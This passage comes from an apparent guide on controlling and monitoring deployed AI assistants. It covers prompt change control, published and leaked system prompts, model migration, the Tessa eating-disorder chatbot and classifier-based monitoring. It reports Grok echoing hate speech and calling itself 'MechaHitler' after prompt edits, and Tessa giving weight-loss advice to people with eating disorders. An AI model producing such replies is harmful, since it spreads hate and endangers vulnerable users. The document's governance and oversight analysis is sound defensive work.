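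If xAI's account is right, another approval rule would not have helped, because xAI already had one. The company needed a technical block on unreviewed edits, and an alarm that would have sounded at 3.15 a.m. if somebody got around the block. Even these controls are weak against an order from the top of a company, because an approver who works for the person demanding the edit may well approve it. No public evidence shows that this happened in May, but the possibility is a good reason to want some check from outside the company.

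### The July update

By July xAI was publishing prompts on GitHub, and people were reading them. Over the 4 July weekend the company added lines to the public instructions telling Grok to treat subjective views from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge reported the change on 7 July (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler".

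xAI blamed something else. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to an "upstream code path", meaning software that does its work before the model receives the text, brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies on X, which puts the switch-off at about 3 p.m., so at least three hours passed between the first observation and the pause.

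Engineers then used ablation to find the lines responsible. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others instructed it to reply as a human would, matching the tone of the post and keeping readers engaged. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to copy the views in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. The company removed the old code, published the new prompt, and wrote that it had "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse", but gave no details of how the new system would do that.

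Willison found that the sentence about not being afraid to offend people was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. The public therefore had no chance to review one of the lines that xAI held responsible, less than two months after the company had promised to show every change.

Willison at first suspected the prompt lines from the holiday weekend, which were public. Willison (2026) also quotes the developer Ian Bicking, who doubted that any prompt edit could push other companies' models into Nazism. Bicking argued that if a few sentences could do this to Grok, xAI had been less careful than they had about the safety of the underlying model.

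The timing partly supports xAI's account. The weekend lines were live by 7 July, while the antisemitic posts Czopek describes date from 8 July, after the code update. But the two sets of lines may have worked together, and Bicking's point holds even if xAI identified the right ones. Outsiders could not repeat the ablation without the full old prompt and the same version of the model. xAI kept the line about politically incorrect claims but added that such claims need "empirical evidence", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

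### When software puts old lines back

According to xAI, somebody changed a program on 7 July, and that program changed the prompt without anyone editing it directly. Rules about who may edit the prompt file would not have covered the change to the program.

Harbour Line could easily make the same mistake. Its software might build the prompt from a general block, a block for the phone app and a block for storms. The storm block dates from a winter when the company refunded every cancelled crossing in full. The company hasn't used it for two years but never deleted it. An engineer rewrites the program that selects the blocks, and a mistake in the new code adds the storm block to every conversation. A colleague reviews the code and finds it reasonable. The owner of the prompt receives no request for approval because the text of every block is unchanged.

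The company should approve the text that the model actually receives. Before each release, a program can assemble the prompt with both the old and the new software and show the owner any difference. Dates, search results and customers' names change constantly, so the program first replaces them with placeholders. Ten optional blocks allow 1,024 combinations, which is too many to read, but the company can record the combinations that occur and require approval for each new one. It should also delete retired blocks from the live software and keep them only in the log.

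Past approval is a poor guarantee that an instruction is still suitable. Somebody may have approved xAI's old instructions when they were new, for a different model or with different surrounding lines. For the same reason, an emergency rollback is safest when it goes back only a version or two.

The table applies the controls to the three incidents, taking xAI's account of each as true.

| Control | February | 14 May | 7 July |
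|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | Would have stopped it, if that person objected | Failed, because somebody got around it | Unlikely to help if the reviewer saw only the code |
| Technical block on unreviewed prompt edits | Would have forced a review | Would have stopped it, unless the person could switch off the block | No help, as nobody edited the prompt |
| Alarm when the live text differs from the approved text | Quicker removal | Quicker removal | Quicker removal, if the alarm covered the assembled text |
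| Approval of the assembled text | Would have forced a review | Would have stopped it, if nobody could bypass it | Would have shown that old lines had returned |

An approver in July might not have guessed what the lines would do, because "Keep it engaging" sounds harmless. But a block of retired text reappearing overnight should be enough to delay a release while someone finds out why.

### Can the public check the prompts?

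Publishing a prompt lets people outside the company notice an edit that everyone inside has approved or missed. They usually notice it after release, so publication can shorten an incident but seldom prevents one. In February, users spotted the bad line and xAI removed it. In July, reporters spotted the weekend change before the worst posts appeared, but xAI left it in place.

Publishing prompt changes worked much better a week after the MechaHitler posts. The new Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler meme. It also sometimes looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own. xAI changed the prompts and posted the edits on GitHub, where Willison could read the exact lines. Three days earlier, he had urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live, because the manual process was "clearly not adequate".

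The repository then went about six months without a recorded update. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed prompts there for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts. By the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, labelled the repository inactive and gave its last change as six months old. That date is better evidence than the page's description, which still calls the repository "actively updated". Either xAI had left all those prompts unchanged for six months, which would be surprising after the edits of July 2025, or it had stopped publishing the changes. It is unclear whether xAI has updated the repository since May.

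xAI did publish other prompts in July 2026, when it released the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, after an outcry over the tool uploading users' files. Willison found the main system prompt in that release. The code arrived as a single upload with no earlier history, so nobody can use it to see how the prompt had changed.

Anthropic has the better record. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) reports that the company began publishing Claude's prompts in August 2024 and promised to keep them up to date. The Future of Life Institute's comparison found that the other six developers it covered published no system prompts for their leading models. The institute's later *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Anthropic with "continuous industry-leading transparency". Each Claude model now has a page with its current prompt and any earlier versions. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t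 want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a program Willison built that checks those pages daily and keeps its own history of the edits. An independent copy is useful because a company could otherwise alter an old version without anyone noticing.

But the pages cover only part of what Claude receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use unpublished versions. Willison points out that the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, another Claude product, are also missing.

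These omissions can mislead a careful reader. The published prompt for the model Fable 5 allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning. The published prompt for its successor, Fable 5.1, had no such rule, so Anthropic appeared to have dropped it. When Willison asked the new model, it described a detailed procedure for ending conversations and said the procedure came from an extra block that the software adds after the core prompt. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but this account fits Anthropic's admission that it publishes only one version.

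*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), a study of 407 system prompts, compares five prompts that Anthropic had published with versions that outsiders claimed to have extracted from the same models. The comparison gives an idea of how much text may be missing.

| | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3,080 words | 20,215 words |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
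| Share about tools and how to use them | 17.1% | 57.2% |

Instructions for using tools dominate Claude's leaked prompts, although someone who read only the published ones would think that safety rules did. The leaked prompts still contain more about safety. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,800 words on it per leaked prompt, compared with 1,060 per published one. Safety takes up a smaller proportion of the leaked prompts because they have so much more text about everything else.

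Patsakis and colleagues warn that nobody has verified the leaks, which may be incomplete, reconstructed or altered. As a partial check, they measured what share of the five-word sequences in each published prompt also appeared in the leaked one. The share was 76% to 94% for four models but only 38% for Sonnet 4.6. A high share shows that the leak contains the published text, but not that the other 17,000 words are authentic, since anyone could copy the public prompt and add to it. The program that sorted the text by subject was right on only 35 of 48 test passages. So the broad pattern is believable, especially since Anthropic confirms that other versions exist, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

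Leaks are even less reliable as a record of edits. One series of leaked Claude prompts changed more than ten times as much from version to version as Anthropic's published series did over a similar period. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the difference to instability in the leaks rather than to changes Anthropic made.

Regulators may see more than the public does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies include the system prompt in a report on each model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, Meta has declined, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this measure. A copy of the prompt in a report does not replace a log, because an edit like the one of 14 May can be made and reversed between two reports.

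Harbour Line could publish its prompt too, but few people would read it. Grok's users found the February line because thousands of them were curious about how Musk's chatbot treated Musk. A ferry company would do better to have someone outside the team, such as an auditor, compare the live prompt with the approved one from time to time.

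## When should prompts and scripts already in use be reviewed, and for what?

A prompt can become wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose Harbour Line cuts its deadline for refund claims from 28 days to 21. Staff update the help centre, the booking site and the posters at the terminal, but the assistant's prompt still gives 28 days, so a passenger who relies on the assistant and claims on day 25 loses her refund. Controls on editing would not catch this, because the live prompt still matches the approved one.

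Scripts, which are replies or dialogue paths written in advance, go out of date in the same way. For example, a scripted message for users who mention suicide is out of date as soon as the helpline it lists changes its number.

### Occasions for a review

| Occasion | What may have gone wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Lines that relied on the old model's habits | The full evaluation suite, then the lines behind any failures |
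| A change in a supplier's product | A new feature answers questions that a script used to handle | A fixed list of questions, reply by reply |
| A change in company policy or law | A line or script gives the old rule | Every text that mentions the rule |
| An incident or near miss | Other lines share the fault | The faulty line and any like it |
| A new group of users | Advice that suited the old users harms the new ones | Scripts, refusals and warnings |
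| A fixed date | Anything that nobody reported | Everything |

News of these events often reaches someone who isn't thinking about the prompt. The manager who signs a new refund policy may not know that the assistant's instructions repeat the old one. The provider's email about a new model goes to whoever opened the account, who may have left the company. Harbour Line can add the prompt's owner to both mailing lists and put the prompt on the checklist that staff follow whenever a price or rule changes. The review on the fixed date covers any events the owner still misses.

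*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) documents in detail the review routine of the researchers who wrote the dialogues for Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot. Seven reviewers divided up the transcripts at least once a month for six months. Each read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month, which took two hours at most. The whole team spent no more than 60 hours reading, plus eight one-hour meetings and the time needed for repairs.

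They recommend regular review even after a team considers its chatbot finished, because later changes can bring new faults. In January 2020, for instance, the team added a reminder for users who had not entered an ID number. The reminder broke the unsubscribe function, so people who typed "STOP" kept receiving messages.

Monthly review was just the team's usual practice, though, and nobody compared it with quarterly review. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data showing that their changes helped users. From 10 March 2020, the reviewers found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of users' comments, which is encouraging, but they had made the repairs themselves.

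Without better evidence, a deployer can decide how often to review by estimating the damage an unnoticed error would do. If an error appears at a random moment and the next review finds it, it lasts half the interval on average. If Harbour Line's assistant answers 30 questions a day about refund deadlines, a wrong deadline reaches about 2,700 people on average with a review every six months, and about 450 with a monthly one. A sensible compromise is to check dates, prices, links and phone numbers every month, which takes minutes, and to reread everything twice a year.

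### A short prompt, line by line

Here is an invented Harbour Line prompt on the day of its half-yearly review.

| Line | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "You are Harbour Line's assistant, built on Model 4." | The company moved to Model 5 in June | Delete the model's name |
| 2. "The summer timetable runs until 28 September 2025." | The date has passed | Tell the assistant to use the timetable lookup |
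| 3. "Send refund claims to the form at this link." | The link leads to an error page | Correct it and add it to a weekly automatic check |
| 4. "Keep every reply under 60 words." | Conflicts with line 5 | Exempt replies about refunds |
| 5. "Explain refund rules in full, with an example." | Conflicts with line 4 | Keep |
| 6. "Do not mention the night boat." | Nobody knows why | Find out, then test without it |
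| 7. "If a passenger mentions suicide, show the crisis message." | No clinician has ever read the message | Send the message and its trigger words to one |
| 8. (No line) | Passengers asked about electric bicycles 40 times last month, and the assistant guessed | Write a rule and some test cases |

Line 6 takes the most work. The reason logged for the edit is "tweak prompt", and the person who made it has left. Deleting the line immediately would be risky because it might come from a legal settlement. Eventually a clerk remembers that the night boat stopped for repairs in 2024. It has been running again since May, but the assistant has been sending passengers to the morning sailing all summer. Running the evaluation suite without line 6 would have revealed the problem only if the suite contained a question about night sailings.

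Reviewers can't find the cases a prompt fails to cover just by rereading it, so they also need a sample of recent conversations. Questions that the assistant guessed at, refused or passed to staff are a good place to start. Each correction goes through the usual tests and approval, because an edit made during a review can do as much harm as any other.

Crisis scripts need review by someone with clinical knowledge who can also see what users typed. In one dialogue, Tessa asked for a small goal for healthy eating. When a user answered "Don't eat", the chatbot congratulated her on "doing this hard work". The praise seems appropriate when read without her answer. Chan and colleagues replaced it with thanks for thinking about the question, but they admit the new reply still didn't address the plan to stop eating.

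The trigger for a crisis script can fail too. Another user wrote that negative conversations about her body were "only hurting myself". The phrase set off the chatbot's suicide questions, which ran in a loop for ten more lines until she gave up and never came back. The team kept the crisis module switched on because it might catch a real emergency. A clinician reviewing line 7 would therefore ask which phrases set off the message and which miss it, whether somebody answers the phone number at night, and whether a passenger who triggered it by mistake can get back to her booking. (Some operators also have a legal duty to keep a crisis protocol, which is a separate matter.)

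### How common are these faults?

Patsakis and colleagues, who compared published and leaked Claude prompts, also searched their whole collection for signs of neglect. They built it in June and July 2026 by merging four public collections of system prompts. It has 407 files from 62 companies, or about 370 distinct texts excluding near-copies. Anthropic had published 31 of the files, and outsiders had extracted or reconstructed the other 376. The researchers used simple programs to search the files for set patterns of words, including pairs of instructions that might conflict.

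| Pair of instructions in the same prompt | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Be brief; be thorough | 286 | 70% |
| Don't use lists; use lists, tables or similar formatting | 116 | 29% |
| Ask clarifying questions; don't ask them | 85 | 21% |
| Follow safety rules; allow unrestricted content | 15 | 4% |

The researchers warn that these flags do not prove a contradiction. A prompt can reasonably ask for both short greetings and thorough reports. Harbour Line's lines 4 and 5 would set off the first flag both before and after the review settled the conflict by exempting refunds.

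The prompt for Cowork, one of Anthropic's products, had the most references that can go out of date, such as links, dates and model names. The program counted 922 in about 34,900 words, but 753 of those were repeated mentions of 15 model names, and only six of the 12 links were different. A list of distinct references is therefore much more useful to a reviewer than a raw count, and it takes an hour or so to check.

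The official Claude prompts published by Anthropic also show how much text can change between reviews. Across 12 versions of the prompt for the Sonnet models, Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words per release. Across nine versions of the Opus prompt, the average was 1,424. These counts include each replaced word twice, but the changes are still large because recent prompts average only about 3,000 words. Even a reviewer who remembers the last version well can miss a lot, so it is safer to compare the two texts with a program.

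The researchers also ran PromptLint, a ready-made checking tool, which flagged over-long sentences in 95% of the prompts. The number of such sentences rose almost exactly in step with prompt length, so the count added little information beyond length. The tool also flagged four files for containing passwords or other secrets, but none of them did. The researchers still recommend automatic checks for stale references and conflicting instructions. These checks are worth having as long as a person reads each result before anyone edits a prompt. The researchers did not test whether any of the flagged faults changed how an assistant behaved.

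An older study, *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), analysed 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 open-source projects on GitHub. Its data stop in August 2024 and cover only Python projects, so it records early habits, and commercial teams may do better today.

Developers added parts to their prompts more than three times as often as they removed them, and few recorded why. Of 931 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a change, only 204 mentioned the prompt at all. The study's headline figure, that developers documented 21.9% of prompt changes, comes from this count and is generous, since 142 of the 204 messages were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Only 62, or 7% of all the messages, gave any detail. These counts are approximate because a language model picked out the relevant messages. After a few years of such changes, one would expect to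 find rules that nobody can explain, like the one about the night boat.

In the same study, a language model flagged 205 of the changes as possibly inconsistent with the rest of the prompt. Two of the researchers read the flagged changes and confirmed 15 conflicts, which is 7% of the flags and about 1% of all the changes. In one case, a prompt required chapters of a meaningful length and, after an edit, also included "Keep it short!". The researchers may have missed some conflicts because they read only the flagged changes, and a single edit has fewer chances to cause a conflict than a whole prompt. Even so, real contradictions are probably far rarer than the 70% in Patsakis and colleagues' table might suggest.

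Tafreshipour and colleagues also tried to check whether the edits had worked, but could run usable tests in only seven of the 101 projects they looked at. The edit had the intended effect in four, no effect in two, and an unintended effect in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the shortage of usable tests shows that developers rarely left one that a later reviewer could repeat.

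### Why a new model can break an old prompt

People usually add lines to a prompt until the model does what they want, so they don't write down what it already did without being told. If a replacement model doesn't do those things, the prompt has a gap that nobody can see by reading it. A line that corrected one model's fault can also restrain another model that never had it.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe the first problem at their own company, Tursio, whose product turns plain-English questions into database queries. The original prompts were a few lines long and worked on GPT-4-32k, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user asked how something had changed "over time", that model sorted the results by date. GPT-4.1 often did not, because the prompt didn't tell it to. In its guide to GPT-4.1, OpenAI warned developers that the model followed explicit instructions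 more closely and was less likely to infer unstated rules.

| Model | Tests passed with the old prompts | Tests passed with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 100% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.3% | – |

Tursio's customers run thousands of queries a day. If live queries failed at the same 2% rate as the tests, 5,000 queries would produce 100 wrong answers.

Both scores of 100% deserve some caution, because the company had adjusted the old prompts until they passed on the old model and the new ones until they passed on GPT-4.1. Each set therefore had an advantage on the model it was written for. Tripathi and colleagues don't give the number of tests. They acknowledge that passing the old tests can't show whether a new model is ready for other questions, and they built a separate set of 110 tests, in three levels of difficulty, for future migrations. The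 first migration took a couple of months, and the company estimates that its new procedure cuts this to a couple of weeks.

A better model can also get questions wrong that its predecessor got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares old and new versions of small, freely downloadable models. One version of Qwen, a Chinese model family, correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the next version named the howler monkey. The researchers had turned off random word selection, so chance doesn't explain the change.

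In the study's five main updates, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming tasks, the old models had solved 43 to 125 problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions, or at least 8%. On a larger programming set, the old models had solved 121 to 296 problems, and the updates broke 17 to 40 of those.

As with prompt edits, the average can rise even when some answers break. If those include the answers about refund deadlines, Harbour Line's passengers are worse off.

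Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers would break from signals such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked for every kind of task. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model, which produced a clear overall gain in only one of the three examples they discuss. Large commercial models may break fewer answers than the small ones they studied, and the study used academic tests, not conversations with customers. Still, a deployer has no good substitute for running its own cases on both versions and reading the ones that passed before and fail now.

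### What pinning a version can and cannot do

Deployers can often avoid a surprise update by pinning the model, which means their software requests one fixed version by its full name instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. Harbour Line can then test the new version while passengers keep using the old one, and switch when the results are good enough.

Pinning a model version works only as long as the provider keeps that version running. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it shut down GPT-4-32k in June 2025. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, and on 14 April 2025 OpenAI announced that this model would shut down on 14 July. A two-month migration fits into three months' notice only if it starts within about four weeks. Migrating is much easier for a team that has an evaluation suite ready than for one that must first work out what its assistant is supposed to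 do.

Even when a model is pinned, the settings and tools around it can change. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, and users got worse answers even though the model names hadn't changed. Changes to a provider's filters or search tool can have the same effect. Pinning also doesn't correct outdated information in a prompt, such as a timetable that ended last September.

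Some deployers cannot pin a model version because they get a finished assistant from a supplier. They may never learn which model it runs on, or even that it has started using one.

### Tessa, 2022 to 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was in that position with Tessa. Psychologists had designed the programme for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder, and excluded people who already had one. It consisted of an introduction and eight conversations made up of prewritten replies. X2AI, a private company later renamed Cass, supplied the software. One of Tessa's prepared answers to questions outside the script was "I'm still learning so I don't have a good answer for that yet."

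The researchers tested this version in a six-month trial, and NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the psychologists, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), "By design it, it couldn't go off the rails."

An X2AI algorithm classified users' comments as positive, negative or unsure so that Tessa could choose a fitting reply. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore not truly rule-based, and Chan and colleagues themselves call it a hybrid. Still, choosing among replies written by a psychologist is far safer than composing new ones.

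Later in 2022, Cass added the ability to compose new responses. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, described a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. Futurism's *We were not consulted about that, and we did not authorize that* reports that Cass updated all its products this way, including Tessa.

Rauws maintained that NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, replied that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have agreed. Cheddar's *how chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line* quotes a NEDA statement describing an arrangement with "zero opportunity for generative programming". Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the wording of the contract. Both sides may be right if a general clause allowed Cass to upgrade its software and nobody at NEDA imagined that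 an upgrade could include such a change.

NEDA had warnings about Tessa. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Somebody quickly removed the text. Rauws later attributed it to the prewritten script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. According to Rauws, NEDA also reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023. Thompson told Michigan Public that she didn't know which event he meant. If Rauws is right, somebody at the charity had seen the new feature's output months before the scandal.

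Tessa's audience was also changing. On 31 March 2023 Thompson told volunteers that NEDA would close its telephone helpline and expand its use of automated help, including Tessa. She later insisted that these were separate decisions and that the chatbot was not a replacement for the helpline. But people who already had an eating disorder were now more likely to use Tessa, which was designed for people who did not. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, told KFF Health News that when she tried Tessa with questions callers often asked her, it gave her unrelated links.

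In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week, eat at most 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, doctors consider that rate of weight loss generally safe for people who need to lose weight, but not for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. A reviewer without clinical knowledge could easily have approved the reply.

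Maxwell described the conversation on social media. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) relays her account that NEDA officials publicly called her claims a lie, then deleted their post after she sent them screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, tried Tessa and got the same recommendation. On 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

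The charity then claimed in a statement to Cheddar that somebody had hacked the chatbot over the weekend. Thompson told VentureBeat that traffic had jumped by 600% and that "bad actors" had been trying to trick Tessa. She added that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had gone off script, which would still be about 25 replies.

The claim that the chatbot was attacked is hard to believe. Maxwell had asked an obvious question, a psychologist had reproduced the result, and Cass confirmed that it had added a feature that could write such replies. On 24 May, national radio had reported the helpline's closure, so many people had an honest reason to try the chatbot that week. NEDA soon blamed Cass's upgrade instead, and both organisations apologised.

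### Contract terms and tests that would have exposed the change

NEDA withdrew its chatbot quickly once it believed the complaint, but it had failed in the months before by not knowing what the chatbot could do. Each of the terms below would have closed one of the gaps. The 30 days are a suggestion, and a deployer could reasonably choose fewer.

| Term | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| Every reply comes from an approved list, and any other kind of reply needs the deployer's written consent | Nobody could have treated generated answers as a routine upgrade |
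| The supplier describes each change to models, scripts, filters or features in plain language 30 days ahead | NEDA would have learned of the new feature in 2022 |
| New features stay off until the deployer has tried them on a test copy | The psychologists could have asked Maxwell's question first |
| Transcripts show the version of the software and whether each reply was scripted or generated | Nobody would have had to argue about where the advice on snacks came from |
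| Both sides sign a short record of every bad reply, including its cause | The report of early 2023 would have named the generative feature |
| The deployer can turn off one feature, or the whole assistant, at any hour | NEDA could have kept the scripted programme running |

The first term has to describe what users may receive. A ban on "AI" would have been useless, because the approved version already used an algorithm to sort comments.

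A supplier can break a contract or interpret it differently, so the deployer also needs its own tests. These would have been easy to run on Tessa because the list of permitted replies was finite. A program could have sent the live chatbot 20 fixed questions every morning and raised an alarm at any reply that wasn't on the list. Cass had upgraded the feature that answered users' own questions, so a test that only covered the eight planned conversations might have missed the change. A question like "How can I lose weight?" should have produced a prepared reply, such as the admission that Tessa had no good answer yet. If Tessa had replied with a fluent list of tips instead, the test would have detected the upgrade on the first day.

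Reading transcripts would probably have worked too, but more slowly. If 0.1% of replies were off script throughout, as Thompson reported for the busy period in May, a reader would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In Chan and colleagues' study, roughly two thirds of the transcript lines came from the chatbot, so one reviewer's monthly share of 4,500 lines included about 3,000 replies. Two hours of reading a month would have given NEDA a good chance of finding the fault, if the reader knew enough about eating disorders to recognise it. It isn't clear whether anyone kept up the monthly reading after the launch.

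Harbour Line can't compare replies with a list, because its assistant words each one afresh. Instead, it can run its evaluation suite on the live assistant every week, even when nobody has announced a change, and look into any case that starts to fail. That will catch a new feature or a missing refund deadline, but not reliably a decline of a few percentage points, which takes hundreds of cases to detect.

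Small organisations may struggle to get such terms. NEDA had helped fund the team that first built Tessa, as Michigan Public reports, but it didn't pay for Cass's service, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A customer that doesn't pay has little bargaining power. But a charity can run the morning test without anyone's permission. If a supplier won't promise to announce its changes, a charity whose users are ill should run that test every day or do without the chatbot.

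## How do operators find out that an assistant has gone wrong?

NEDA learned about Tessa's diet advice because Sharon Maxwell asked the chatbot an obvious question and described the answer on social media. Operators have other ways to find out, but each misses some problems.

| Source of warning | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers, which sort conversations into harmful and harmless | Known kinds of harm, at any volume | Kinds of harm that nobody has defined |
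| Test questions repeated on the live assistant | Faults that affect most answers to a question | Intermittent faults, and questions not on the list |
| User ratings | Replies that annoy people | Replies that please people and harm them |
| Complaints | Faults that users recognise and mind | Errors that users believe |
| Staff use | Odd habits and changes of tone | Problems of users who are unlike the staff |
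| Outside researchers and the press | Harm that the operator never looked for | Most of what happens in private conversations |

There is no accepted standard for combining these sources. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST, gathered the views of about 200 outside experts and of staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants found it unclear what to monitor and what to do after detecting an anomaly. They also doubted that human reviewers could keep up as an assistant gained users.

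### When users notice more than the tests

In August 2025 three software bugs made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why the company's tests missed them. The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At that rate, about four questions in a 500-question test would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all four answers had failed, the score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes, which made the damage harder to detect.

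Users could notice the problem more easily because each sent many requests, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted.

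But complaints are hard to interpret. The three bugs had different symptoms, so the reports contradicted each other, and at first Anthropic could not tell them from normal variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Code in spring 2026, when some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response, according to Fortune (2026).

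Sorting complaints by subject helps operators notice a fault much sooner. Suppose Harbour Line gets 20 complaints a day, and a wrong refund deadline adds five more. The daily total normally varies by four or five anyway, so the manager would need about a week to be confident that something had changed. But if only two complaints a day are normally about refunds, seven would stand out on the first day, because that many would occur by chance only about once in 220 days.

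OpenAI has tried to find faults that users don't report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company had language models read past ChatGPT conversations, pick out those in which the user's mood worsened, and look for a cause in the assistant's replies. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in these conversations. In one, a user had felt an earthquake, but ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and insisted that there was no evidence of one nearby. The language models also found some faults that the users apparently hadn't noticed.

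Because this method starts with people who become unhappier, it could easily miss someone whom the assistant flatters into a bad decision.

### What privacy limits cost

Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, especially ones that nobody has reported. In August 2025 these rules kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. OpenAI's mood analysis covers only people whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. If people with medical or legal troubles opt out more often, which seems plausible, the analysis will miss more of the conversations where a bad answer does the most damage. Organisations also struggle to pool what they find because activity logs, as Rao and colleagues point out, may contain personal data that they cannot legally share without consent.

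The limits are still worth having, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want an engineer to read, and they would probably stop if they thought one might. A report button is a simple partial remedy, because it sends the conversation along with the complaint and leaves the choice to the user. Harbour Line could put one under every reply. It would help the company find rude or useless answers, but a passenger who believes a false refund deadline has no reason to press it.

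### What 1,090 flags a day mean

Automated classifiers avoid some of these problems because they can check every conversation without a person reading it, but most of what they flag may be harmless.

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest flags 90 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. It misses ten harmful conversations, and only about 8% of its flags are correct. Most of the flags are wrong despite the low error rate because there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

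If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, the day's flags take 91 hours. At six hours of reading per shift, the operator needs 16 reviewers on duty every day, or about 23 employees working five-day weeks, not counting cover for holidays and illness. The operator can reduce the work by making the classifier stricter, but is then likely to miss more real problems. The strict and loose settings below are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

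| Setting | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Share of flags that are real | Harmful, missed | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 41% | 30 | 14 hours |
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 | 91 hours |
| Loose: catches 97%, wrongly flags 1% | 97 | 10,000 | 1% | 3 | 841 hours |

A loose setting makes sense for instructions on suicide methods, and a strict one for rudeness. The operator can also have a slower, more capable model reread the flags before any person does. If that model kept 95% of the real flags and threw out 90% of the false ones, reviewers would get about 186 flags, almost half of them real. This estimate holds only if the two models make different mistakes, which they may not. Sheahan found that newer models were better at finding real faults without raising false alarms,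 so a second check like this is becoming more useful.

Eleven flags out of twelve are false, so a single ordinary flag shouldn't wake anybody at night. An alarm on the daily total is more sensible, but it misses all but large increases in harm. Chance alone moves a total of 1,090 by about 33, so if the alarm sounds at three times that variation, the number of harmful conversations has to rise from 100 to about 210 to set it off. The number of flags that reviewers have confirmed as real is a much better measure. It is normally about 90 and varies by nine or ten, so with the same threshold, roughly 32 extra harmful conversations would be enough. Weekends and news events make real traffic more variable than this, and the operator still has to decide separately which alarms oblige it to stop the assistant. A round-the-clock team like the one xAI promised for Grok also needs this kind of sorting,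 or it will spend most of its time reading harmless conversations.

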